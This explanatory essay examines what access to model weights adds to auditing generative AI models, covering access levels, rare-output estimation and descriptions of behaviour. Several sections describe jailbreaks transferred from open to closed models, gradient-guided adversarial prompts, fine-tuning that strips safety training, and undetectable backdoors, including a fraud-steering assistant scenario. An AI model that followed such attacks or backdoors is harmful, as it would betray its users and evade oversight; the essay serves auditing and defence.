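# What access to model weights contributes to understanding the behaviour of generative AI models

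## The kinds of access and what each lets an outsider do

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, sound or code in response to an input. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training on a very large body of examples. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, inspect and alter the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let the public send inputs and read the replies. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook on language technology, calls the first kind of model open-weight and the second closed-weight or proprietary. Researchers, regulators and business customers have reasons to want to know how a model will behave, but many of them can only exchange messages with it. How much more they would learn from the weights depends on what the weights are and how the model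 uses them to produce its output.

### From text to probabilities

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the tokens before it. The model replaces each input token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each multiply and add the numbers using their own weights. The last layer's vector for the last token is the internal state that the model uses to make its prediction. *Transformers*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes the final step. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector, and the model multiplies the internal state with each of these vectors to get one score per token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

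A toy model with a vocabulary of two words and a state of two numbers illustrates the arithmetic. A user asks it whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and its layers compute the state (2, 1). The vector for "yes" is (1, 0) and the vector for "no" is (0, 1), so the score of "yes" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and the score of "no" is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e is about 2.72, "yes" has a probability of about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, and "no" has a probability of about 0.27. Real models do the same calculation with longer vectors and larger vocabularies. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, 126 layers, a state of 16,384 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

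Ordinary software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. It may draw the token at random according to the probabilities, or always take the most likely one. Jurafsky and Martin also describe temperature, a number by which the software divides the scores before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy scores become 4 and 2, and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.88. The operator chooses the temperature, which is not part of the weights.

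In the toy model, the two word vectors are weights because they stay the same for every prompt. The state (2, 1) consists of activations, the numbers the model computes for a particular prompt. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities, here −0.31 for "yes" and −1.31 for "no". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) expresses the probability of a passage as a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it. Researchers prefer log-probabilities for longer texts because logarithms turn this product into a sum.

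Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which for language models is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. If the right answer about the mushroom was "no", the loss is 1.31. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and training moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose that only the two word vectors can move, with a step size of 0.1. After one step, the vector for "yes" is (0.85, −0.07), the vector for "no" is (0.15, 1.07), and the probability of "yes" has dropped to 0.57. A second step lowers it to 0.43. Fine-tuning applies this same procedure to an existing model, using a smaller set of examples.

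Many image generators have weights, activations and gradients but no next-token probabilities, because they make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

### What different observers of the toy model learn

A person who sees only the model's text gets the answer "yes", or occasionally "no". Asking a hundred times gives an estimate of the probability of "yes" with a standard error of about four percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes roughly 2,000 questions. If the software always picks the most likely token, every reply is "yes", and repeated questions can't distinguish a probability of 0.73 from one of 0.99. An undisclosed temperature also makes the replies ambiguous, since 88 "yes" replies in a hundred could come from these weights at a temperature of 0.5 or from quite different weights at a temperature of 1.

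Log-probabilities let evaluators read off how likely an output is from a single query, instead of estimating it from samples. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a practical reason for sharing them. The gain is largest for rare outputs, which might take a very long time to appear in samples.

An outsider who can see activations can distinguish states that produce the same probabilities. The state (1, 0) would give the scores 1 and 0, and "yes" would again have probability 0.73, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But the state (2, 1) contains some evidence for "no", outweighed by stronger evidence for "yes", while (1, 0) contains no evidence for "no". Interpreting activations is harder than observing them, because the numbers in a real model are unlabelled. *Statistical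 Methods in Generative AI* (2025) confines itself mostly to black-box methods, partly because internal information from such complicated networks is hard to use.

Someone who can also change the state can test an idea about it. Setting the first number to zero turns (2, 1) into (0, 1), and "yes" falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The same operation turns (1, 0) into (0, 0), which puts "yes" at 0.50. Adding the direction (0, 1) to the original state gives (2, 2), which also puts "yes" at 0.50; researchers call this kind of addition steering. Both operations affect only the current run, whereas retraining changes the weights and therefore the answers to later questions too. Retraining shows how much training it takes to reach a different answer. In the toy case, two small steps were enough to make "no" the likelier word, which nobody could have worked out from the "yes" replies alone.

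### Names for the levels, and where authors disagree

The usual names for the kinds of access, black-box, grey-box and white-box, come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI. Black-box access lets a person design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as sampling probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. The paper adds a fourth kind, outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer made the model and how people use it, such as training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results.

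They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any procedure on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy the weights. By their account, it permits every other technique that white-box access does. For most investigations, then, what an outsider can do with the model matters more than who has the file.

Other authors use the same black-, grey- and white-box labels but draw the boundaries between them differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) covers audits in general, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers independent checks on the leading AI companies, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) covers investigations after something has gone wrong.

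| Work | Grey-box access includes | White-box access includes | Place of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Input embeddings, some activations, sampling probabilities | Weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning | Outside-the-box |
| Cen and Alur | Log-probabilities | Weights, training procedure, source code | Usually not in white-box |
| Charnock and colleagues | Log-probabilities, some activations, fine-tuning on own data | Full view and control of activations and gradients, fine-tuning with own loss function | A separate scale for information |
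| Brundage and colleagues | Written reasoning steps, scores, samples of internal logs | Weights, architecture, all internal components | White-box |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Usage logs, system prompts, records of tool use | Weights, training settings, the training pipeline | White-box |

The classification of fine-tuning is the least settled. Charnock and colleagues list fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box in their overview of methods, but the definition in their text puts the ability to fine-tune under white-box. Fine-tuning is hard to place because a developer can offer it as a service, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. The customer uploads examples and gets back an altered model to query, without seeing its weights. The customer can therefore change the weights to some extent without being able to inspect them, which doesn't fit a scale that ranks access by how much an outsider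 can see. Cen and Alur place fine-tuning somewhere between black-box access and possession of the weights.

Some uses of these terms differ even more. The "grey-box" attacker in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) knows how the developer fine-tuned the model and on how many examples, but cannot see its internals. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) avoids the colour terms and ranks six levels of release from fully closed to fully open, with downloadable models one step below fully open. That scale describes what a developer releases, which is only a rough guide to what a recipient can do with it. For questions about weights, the definitions of Casper and colleagues are the most useful because they separate the weights from the training data, and many people have one without the other.

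### Four things that come with the weights

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can query the same version as often as they like, for years. This is the simplest benefit of having the weights, and it doesn't require examining the model's internals. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists this stability and the absence of usage limits among the advantages of local hosting. A closed model can change between an experiment and its repetition, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that silent updates by the provider break reproducibility for black-box investigators. A developer could offer much of the same benefit without releasing the weights, by keeping old versions available and lifting usage limits. When a study of an open model succeeds where a study of a closed one failed, the stable version and unlimited queries may be the only reason.

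People who have a model's weights can run as many queries as they can pay for. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision took at least eleven Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $300,000 upfront, not including servers. Storing each weight with half as many bits reduced this to eight processors and $200,000. This compression can make a model perform worse, so someone who studies the compressed version may be studying a slightly different model. Much smaller models can run on a personal computer.

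Reading a model's internals is a separate benefit of access, but it requires handling a lot of data as well as having permission. Llama 3.1 405B produces 16,384 numbers after each of its 126 layers, or about two million for every token of text. Investigators therefore need tools to pick out what matters. One is a probe, a small model they train to detect a single property from these activations, such as whether a reply is a lie.

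A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that it affects the reply. The third benefit, the ability to intervene, lets an investigator test for that effect. If removing or adding the direction that the probe found changes the output, the investigator has evidence of a cause. Gradients taken with respect to the input instead of the weights also help, because they indicate which changes to a prompt would make a given output more likely. This allows a directed search, whereas a black-box investigator has to find such changes by trial and error.

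Retraining needs the most hardware of the four. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Other methods need less, including low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Transformers* explains. LoRA freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to them, and trains only those two matrices. For a square matrix of 16,384 rows and a rank of 16, that means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 268 million. A person who holds the weights can choose any training examples and loss function, whereas customers of a fine-tuning service are limited to what the developer allows.

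### What the weights leave out

The weights do not contain the training data in a form that a person could list or search, though a model may reproduce passages from the data. They also do not record how the developer chose the data, what the developer tried and abandoned, or why. Cen and Alur point out that this missing information matters in law, where culpability often depends on intent. Conversely, the same data can lead to models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so somebody who has the data but not the trained model cannot work out how the model behaves.

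The product around the model is missing too. Most chat services put a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, before the user's message. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Filters may block some inputs and outputs, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide such layers and so distort a user's impression of the model. Other software may search documents, call tools or route a request to one of several models.

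Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the document store, instructions smuggled into a prompt, an update to the model, or a weak check on the tool that executes transactions. Only the poisoned data and the update would have changed the weights. If the cause was one of the other three, an investigator with access only to the weights could search them thoroughly, correctly find nothing wrong with the model, and still miss the fault in the assistant.

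### Four senses of understanding

The level of access a person needs depends on what they want to understand. For many purposes it is enough to predict a behaviour, meaning a regularity that can be stated as a rule linking inputs to outputs. For example, the toy model answers "yes" to the mushroom question about 73 times in a hundred, which an outsider can establish by asking it repeatedly, without seeing inside the model.

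The state (2, 1) only begins to explain the behaviour. It shows that a stronger consideration outweighed one in favour of "no". A complete explanation also requires finding out what in the question produced the two numbers, and checking by intervention that they have the effects they appear to have.

Behaviour that nobody suspected is hard to find because an outsider doesn't know which questions to ask. A question about another mushroom might lead to the state (0, 3) and to "no" with probability 0.95, but repeating the original question would never reveal this. Weights could help if examining the internals revealed the unusual case before anyone thought of the question, but a good guess at the right prompt would work just as well.

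The remaining sense is comparing models. Two toy models with the same word vectors might arrive at different results for the mushroom question, one at (2, 1) and the other at (1, 0). Their replies follow the same probabilities and differ only when an investigator sets the first number to zero. This is a difference in behaviour only if some real question has the same effect as the investigator's intervention. Otherwise, the models differ only in construction. Comparison is harder still when different developers trained the models separately, because the first number in one may not represent the same thing as the first number in the other.

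## The arguments for weight access and for its limits

At the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading AI models consisted mostly of sending prompts and judging the replies. Casper and colleagues argue that such audits cannot be rigorous, and that auditors who also have the weights can find more problems and explain them better. They survey other researchers' work and report no new experiments, so they give reasons to expect a benefit from weights but do not measure it. Later experiments have tested several of those expectations.

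### What querying misses

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. Standard test sets have often missed jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A single bad reply proves that a problem exists, but evaluators can't rule out problems from good replies alone. They also have to assume something about how the model responds to untested inputs.

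Testing a model by asking it questions has other problems, even when the questions are good. If a chat service refuses to explain how to make a poison, an outsider can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give often don't match how they reached the answer. When a test does find a failure, the replies rarely show its cause. The developer can then do little except train the model on the examples that went wrong, which may leave similar failures in place.

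Some of these difficulties can be addressed without access to weights. A developer could let auditors query the model without its filters, and auditors could keep their questions secret. The case for weights is strongest for the other two difficulties, the size of the input space and the lack of explanations, because better query access would not remove them.

### What the weights add

Gradient-guided search for inputs that make a model fail works best on images, where every pixel can change by a small amount. Text is harder because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". A common workaround is to treat tokens as if they could vary continuously, use the gradient to shortlist replacements, and then test those on the real model. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so neither a human tester nor a program that writes natural-sounding prompts is likely to find them.

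Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. Researchers developed several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by optimising prompts on open models and then sending them to the closed ones. This is a reason for access to some model's weights, but not necessarily to those of the model being audited.

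Their main example of interpretation concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. An auditor who can only query the model must compare its replies to both kinds of user. An auditor with access to its activations could train a probe on them to guess the user's politics. If the probe failed, this would be evidence that the model lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers, even to questions that nobody asked.

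The reasoning is sound, but an auditor will seldom get that result. If a user writes "I'm a conservative", the model's activations almost certainly encode that fact, because it may be relevant to the rest of the conversation. The probe would then succeed, but that would not show whether the model uses the information. A failure would also be inconclusive, because a better probe might have succeeded.

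Fine-tuning addresses another weakness of querying, which is that a refusal doesn't show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or is withholding it. Developers train models to withhold such knowledge, but several research groups have undone most of this training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can do the same to check whether the knowledge is still there.

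Cen and Alur make a simpler argument that doesn't depend on how well any of these methods work. Someone with the weights can run the model on a prompt, read off the log-probabilities and sample a reply. But a reply isn't enough to determine the log-probabilities, and the log-probabilities aren't enough to determine the weights. Access to weights is therefore strictly stronger than access to log-probabilities, which is strictly stronger than black-box access. They compare a black-box auditor to someone who can crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who can also inspect every part.

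This ordering covers what an auditor could learn, but not how much an auditor with a given budget will learn. Cen and Alur conclude that no form of access is best for every purpose. Black-box tests take less expertise to run and work unchanged on models of different designs. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits compare how often a tool selects candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. An auditor can estimate these rates by running the tool on enough applications, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for stronger access in this case.

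### Behaviour too rare to sample

Estimating a very low rate by querying takes many prompts. Suppose that one random prompt in a million triggers some behaviour. The chance that none of n independent prompts triggers it is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−n/1,000,000). For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, this must fall to 0.05, so n must be 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about three million. A million prompts give a 63% chance, and a test set of a thousand gives 0.1%.

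Srivastava (2026) derives the general formula in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* and also considers an evaluator who chooses each prompt based on earlier replies. If the triggers are randomly distributed among the possible prompts, adapting in this way doesn't help, and the chance of hitting a trigger is at most the number of prompts tried times the triggers' frequency. Real triggers often follow some pattern, so an evaluator with a good guess about the pattern can do much better.

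Users send far more prompts than testers do. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. A behaviour that occurs on one prompt in a million would occur about a thousand times in a billion prompts.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, examined whether gradients and activations could reduce the computation needed to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled Python code. For each model and input type, they picked 256 tokens that the model ranked first on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true frequencies by running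 each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. With that many runs, simple sampling would almost always have found no input on which the model ranked the chosen token first.

One of Wu and Hilton's approaches, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distorted distribution in which the behaviour is more common, then corrects for the distortion. If the only prompt that produces the behaviour has a natural probability of one in a million, and the distorted distribution raises this to one in a hundred, the prompt will turn up about ten times in a thousand draws. Each appearance counts for 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to decide which tokens to make more common. The method still requires at least one sampled input that produces the behaviour.

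Their other approach, which needs no such input, collects the model's final internal states on ordinary inputs, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would lead to the target token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. To show why it could be useful, Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, so importance sampling would fail, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of the probability at once.

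In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling gave the best estimates, and recombining activations also beat simple sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026) later compared the methods on the same models and inputs in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They report that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies, which nobody would know for a new model. Recombining activations avoided the zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

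Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks the rare event into a chain of likelier steps. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, the whole chain has a probability of one in a million. The method starts from typical activations and moves them towards the target one step at a time. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered. A safety team that worries more about missing a danger than about false alarms might still prefer estimates that are too high.

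These experiments involve models of at most four layers and outputs of a single token. Angell and colleagues studied full replies from five open-weight chat models, using 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To estimate the probability of a harmful reply with fewer samples, they steered the model's activations to create a less safe version, sampled replies from that version, and reweighted each reply by its probability under the original model. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method works on models of practical size, but it applies to rare replies to requests that someone has already thought of.

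Some forecasts of a model's behaviour require access to its log-probabilities but not its weights. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used log-probabilities to measure how close each test prompt came to producing a dangerous reply, even when the model refused. On a suitable scale, the highest of these risks rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small set and extended it to larger sets. Their forecasts from 900 prompts of the highest risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse tests. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it cannot detect triggers that occur only in other kinds of prompt.

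Srivastava also calculates how many samples an evaluator would need with a probe that detects the trigger from inside the model. An evaluator whose probe is right 60% of the time needs sixteen times as many samples as one whose probe is right 90% of the time. But in the theorem, this evaluator can also draw on prompts from real use, which the black-box evaluator does not have, so the result doesn't isolate the contribution of the weights.

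### Flaws that the weights do not reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models no efficient method can find a hidden trigger by reading the weights, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor: with a secret key, it can change a few digits of any application so that the program approves it. For certain simple models, nobody without the key can, in any reasonable time, tell the tampered program from one without a backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. The firm follows the agreed training procedure exactly, except that the random numbers it uses have a hidden pattern.

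The proof relies partly on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have studied lattice problems closely because newer encryption methods also depend on them. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and classifiers built on random features. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that when testers can only send queries, a dishonest trainer can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier. Even these results therefore give some support to the case for weight access, because backdoors are guaranteed to stay hidden in far fewer models when the auditor can read the weights.

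*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended undetectable backdoors to some language models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this construction is far from practical, and that it requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. Their own proof covers deep networks whose first layer compresses the input using fixed random numbers, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers.

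In such a network, the planted secret is a pattern that someone can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. Anyone who knows the secret can therefore produce two quite different inputs that give nearly the same output. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than chance at telling whether somebody had tampered with the network. Untampered networks of this type also have such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently.

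An ordinary chat model doesn't meet these conditions, since its token vectors are learned in training rather than fixed random numbers. The proofs rule out an efficient inspection method that works on every possible model, but they give no estimate of how often flaws in real models would escape inspection. Users may also be able to disable a backdoor they can't find. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to the inputs can do this if the user knows roughly how large the secret changes are. Further training is less dependable because some of their backdoors survive it.

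### Access without an explanation

*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) argues, under the heading "Access is not a silver bullet", that access to models isn't enough to explain their behaviour. If every industry laboratory published all its models tomorrow, researchers would learn basic facts, such as the size of ChatGPT, but they still couldn't explain how it writes a short story on almost any theme. Nobody can explain how a person writes one either, because there is no good account of what writing a short story consists of.

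One possible explanation is that the model stitches together long passages from its training data. Holtzman and colleagues accept that models memorise a good deal, but cite evidence that they also produce text that is not a trivial recombination of the data. A better explanation would identify strategies that a model uses across many tasks and account for its mistakes as well as its successes. They propose that researchers first catalogue models' behaviours and then look for the mechanisms behind them.

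They develop the argument with an imaginary model called the Newformer. A laboratory releases it, and it beats existing transformers on most benchmarks. It has no attention, the mechanism by which a transformer brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and gradients cannot pass through some of its parts. The training data are public, but nobody can afford to retrain it, and smaller versions don't behave in the same way. Outsiders would have the weights and the data, but many of their tools would still be useless, including some that Casper and colleagues recommend, such as gradient-guided search.

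Methods for studying a model's internals can become obsolete when architectures change. Earlier language models were often recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Researchers had developed ways to visualise the gates that control this memory, but transformers have no such gates, and researchers switched to them without a full theory of how the older models worked. Descriptions of behaviour last longer because researchers can ask the same questions of any text model, such as whether it copies phrases from its prompt or makes mistakes when words are misspelled.

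Descriptions of behaviour can also guide work on the internals. Researchers noticed that transformers copy from their input and then found the components that do the copying, which led them to other components that continue more abstract patterns. Holtzman and colleagues argue that people who study a network from the bottom up don't know which of its regularities matter unless they have a behaviour to explain.

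The two arguments are compatible on the main point. Casper and colleagues focus on the information an auditor can obtain, and Holtzman and colleagues on the concepts needed to interpret it. An auditor who wants to know whether a model will explain how to build a bomb can benefit from the weights without any theory of conversation. But someone has to specify the target. Wu and Hilton chose a token, Angell and colleagues used a program that scores replies for harm, and the auditor in the sycophancy example decided to look for the user's politics. Gradients would be little help in measuring how often a model writes dull stories until someone had defined dullness well enough to score it.

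Casper and colleagues hope that a thorough understanding of a model's computations will let auditors gather evidence that whole classes of failure are absent, though they acknowledge nobody has yet managed this at scale. Holtzman and colleagues, by contrast, expect interpretation to be difficult until researchers can describe behaviour better, and want more studies that treat models as black boxes.

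Even so, they call open models necessary for their own programme, which relies on recording a model's internal state, repeating an experiment exactly, and altering a copy without losing the original. The user of a closed service can't be sure of doing any of these. Companies also fix odd behaviour when they learn of it, so a researcher who tests a hypothesis through a closed service may change the results of the next test.

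## What counts as a behaviour and how to state one

The complaint "the chatbot is evasive" doesn't specify which questions lead to evasion or what an evasive reply looks like. No reply could prove it wrong, and it gives an investigator little to look for, in the weights or anywhere else. Holtzman and colleagues argue that access to a model is no substitute for a good description of what it does, and they propose a form for such descriptions and a way to score them.

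### A rule and what it is worth

A generative model can be treated as a function M that takes an input x and a source of randomness r and returns an output, M(x, r). For a chat model, x is the prompt, r is the series of random draws that pick the tokens, and M(x, r) is the reply. A behaviour is another function, B, that takes x and predicts some feature of the output. For an image generator, B might give the probability that the picture will contain a dog. For a language model, it might predict whether the reply will get stuck repeating itself.

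To compare rules, Holtzman and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a chat model gives four types of reply (short English, long English, short French and long French), each a quarter of the time. The entropy of the reply type is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which means that it takes two yes-or-no questions to pin the type down. The rule "the model replies in the language of the question" rules out two of the four types and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The value of a rule is its mutual information with the output, which is the entropy without the rule minus the entropy with it:

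I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

If the rule were right only 90% of the time in each language, it would convey about 0.53 bits.

Anyone can make a rule more accurate by adding exceptions, so Holtzman and colleagues also charge for length. Their preferred rule minimises |C(B)| + αH(M | B). The first term is the number of bits needed to write the rule down. The second is the uncertainty that remains, multiplied by a weight α, which can be thought of as the number of replies the rule has to cover. Suppose the language rule takes 100 bits to write, and a longer rule that also predicts the length of every reply takes 400. The totals are then:

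| Replies covered (α) | No rule | Language rule | Longer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 150 | 400 |
| 200 | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 400 |

The language rule is worth having after 100 replies, and the longer one overtakes it after 300.

### When the best explanation is the model itself

If the software always picks the most likely token, the randomness has no effect, and the most informative rule is a copy of the model. Holtzman and colleagues call this case degenerate because the copy, which anyone who downloads the weights already has, predicts everything without helping to explain it.

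The length penalty usually counts against the copy. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, takes about 6.5 trillion bits to write down at 16 bits per weight. But the investigator chooses α, and a large enough value would make even this copy the best rule. The formula can rank explanations for a given purpose, but it doesn't determine how short an explanation must be for a person to understand it.

People who study internals face the same difficulty. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote the weights of a very simple one-layer transformer as tables showing which earlier tokens the model uses and how they change its prediction. They write that no algorithmic mystery remains in such a model, but a single table can have 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to keep in mind. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) counts a description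 of a component as a real explanation only if it is shorter than a list of the component's outputs for every possible input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that some methods look for short descriptions of a model's activations and others for short descriptions of the weights it uses on an input, although the goal is a short description of the computation.

### The choice of inputs

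How informative a rule is depends on which inputs the model receives. If every user writes in English, the rule about the language of the reply adds no information. Holtzman and colleagues call the case where every possible input is equally likely the "mechanistic distribution". Almost all strings of tokens are gibberish, so a good rule under this distribution would have to predict how the model responds to gibberish. That is close to the aim of fully reverse-engineering a model, but it has little to do with what users will see.

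The choice of inputs matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a backdoor makes a model misbehave on one prompt in a million, and a rule predicts exactly when. Under ordinary use, the rule conveys about 0.00002 bits per reply, much less than a rule about a trivial habit of style. If half of the test prompts contain the trigger, the same rule conveys a full bit. Mutual information tends to be higher for rules that cover common events, whether or not those events matter, so a safety investigator has to choose inputs that reflect the possible harm.

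Mutual information also doesn't distinguish causes from correlations. If the French-speaking users of a service mostly ask about cooking, the rule "questions about cooking get French replies" will convey some information about the language of a reply, even though the topic has no effect on it. An investigator can expose the mistake without the weights by asking about cooking in English, but establishing a cause inside the model requires intervening on its internals.

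### Behaviour and training data

Holtzman and colleagues distinguish four relations between what a model produces and what was in its training data:

- **Shared** behaviour appears in both. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, writes a summary when "TL;DR" follows an article, as people do online.
- **Idiosyncratic** behaviour appears in the output without any apparent cause in the data. Some translation models occasionally return an empty translation.
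- **Contingent** behaviour occurs when one pattern in the data produces a different pattern in the output. The suggested example is DALL-E 2, an image generator for which certain nonsense words seemed to call up consistent kinds of picture.
- **Unexpressed** behaviour appears in the data but not in the output. Long novels keep their plots consistent, which the models of 2023 could not do over very long documents.

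The DALL-E 2 example is disputed. Holtzman and colleagues explain that the dispute is hard to settle because showing that one nonsense word lacks its supposed meaning doesn't show that the model has no hidden vocabulary.

Sorting a behaviour into one of these groups usually requires the training data, so someone who has only the weights may never learn whether an odd behaviour came from that data.

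### Why a benchmark score does not name a behaviour

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Suppose two models each get half of the sums right on an arithmetic benchmark. The first solves every sum with numbers of up to three digits and fails on all the longer ones, while the second's mistakes follow no pattern. The rule "it is right when the numbers have at most three digits" gives 1 bit of information about whether an answer from the first model will be correct, and none for the second. A user can work out which of the first model's answers to trust from this rule, but not from the score.

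Holtzman and colleagues compare this to working out a bicycle's gears from data about its performance. They also give cases in which a score misled researchers about what a model was doing. Systems could do well on SNLI, a well-known test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, after reading only the second sentence. Standard measures for image captions sometimes gave models higher scores for mentioning objects that weren't in the picture, because the wording then came closer to captions written by people.

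Benchmarks are also a poor way to discover behaviour. Researchers got the idea of typing "TL;DR" after an article by looking at what GPT-2 wrote, and no score could have led them to it. But once somebody has named a behaviour, evaluators can create many new tests by combining it with any of the tasks the model performs. For example, a model that can hide a secret word in a poem may also be able to hide one in computer code.

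### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A statement about behaviour may describe a capability, which is what a model can do when brought to do its best, or a propensity, which is what it tends to do without being steered towards it. A few clear successes can establish a capability, but failures can't rule one out because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt. A propensity is about how often the model does something, so it depends on the range of prompts.

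Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add a mathematical difference between capabilities and propensities. More capability never makes success on a task less likely, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model picks the $500 gamble, and an overcautious one takes the $10.

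Their formula for the probability of success multiplies two curves, one that rises at the lower limit of the acceptable range and one that falls at the upper limit, then scales the product to peak at 1. On their scale of risk aversion, the limits for this question are −3 and 1. With the slope of the curves set to 1, a model at −1 is certain to choose well, one at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one at 3 about 4%. Removing the upper limit turns the formula into a standard model of capability.

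Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities in twelve models, including the closed models GPT-4o and o1, using only prompts and replies. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 was extremely risk-seeking, scoring −2.79 for risk aversion. System prompts that asked for more or less of a trait usually shifted the measured value as intended. A statement about a model's propensity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the system prompt.

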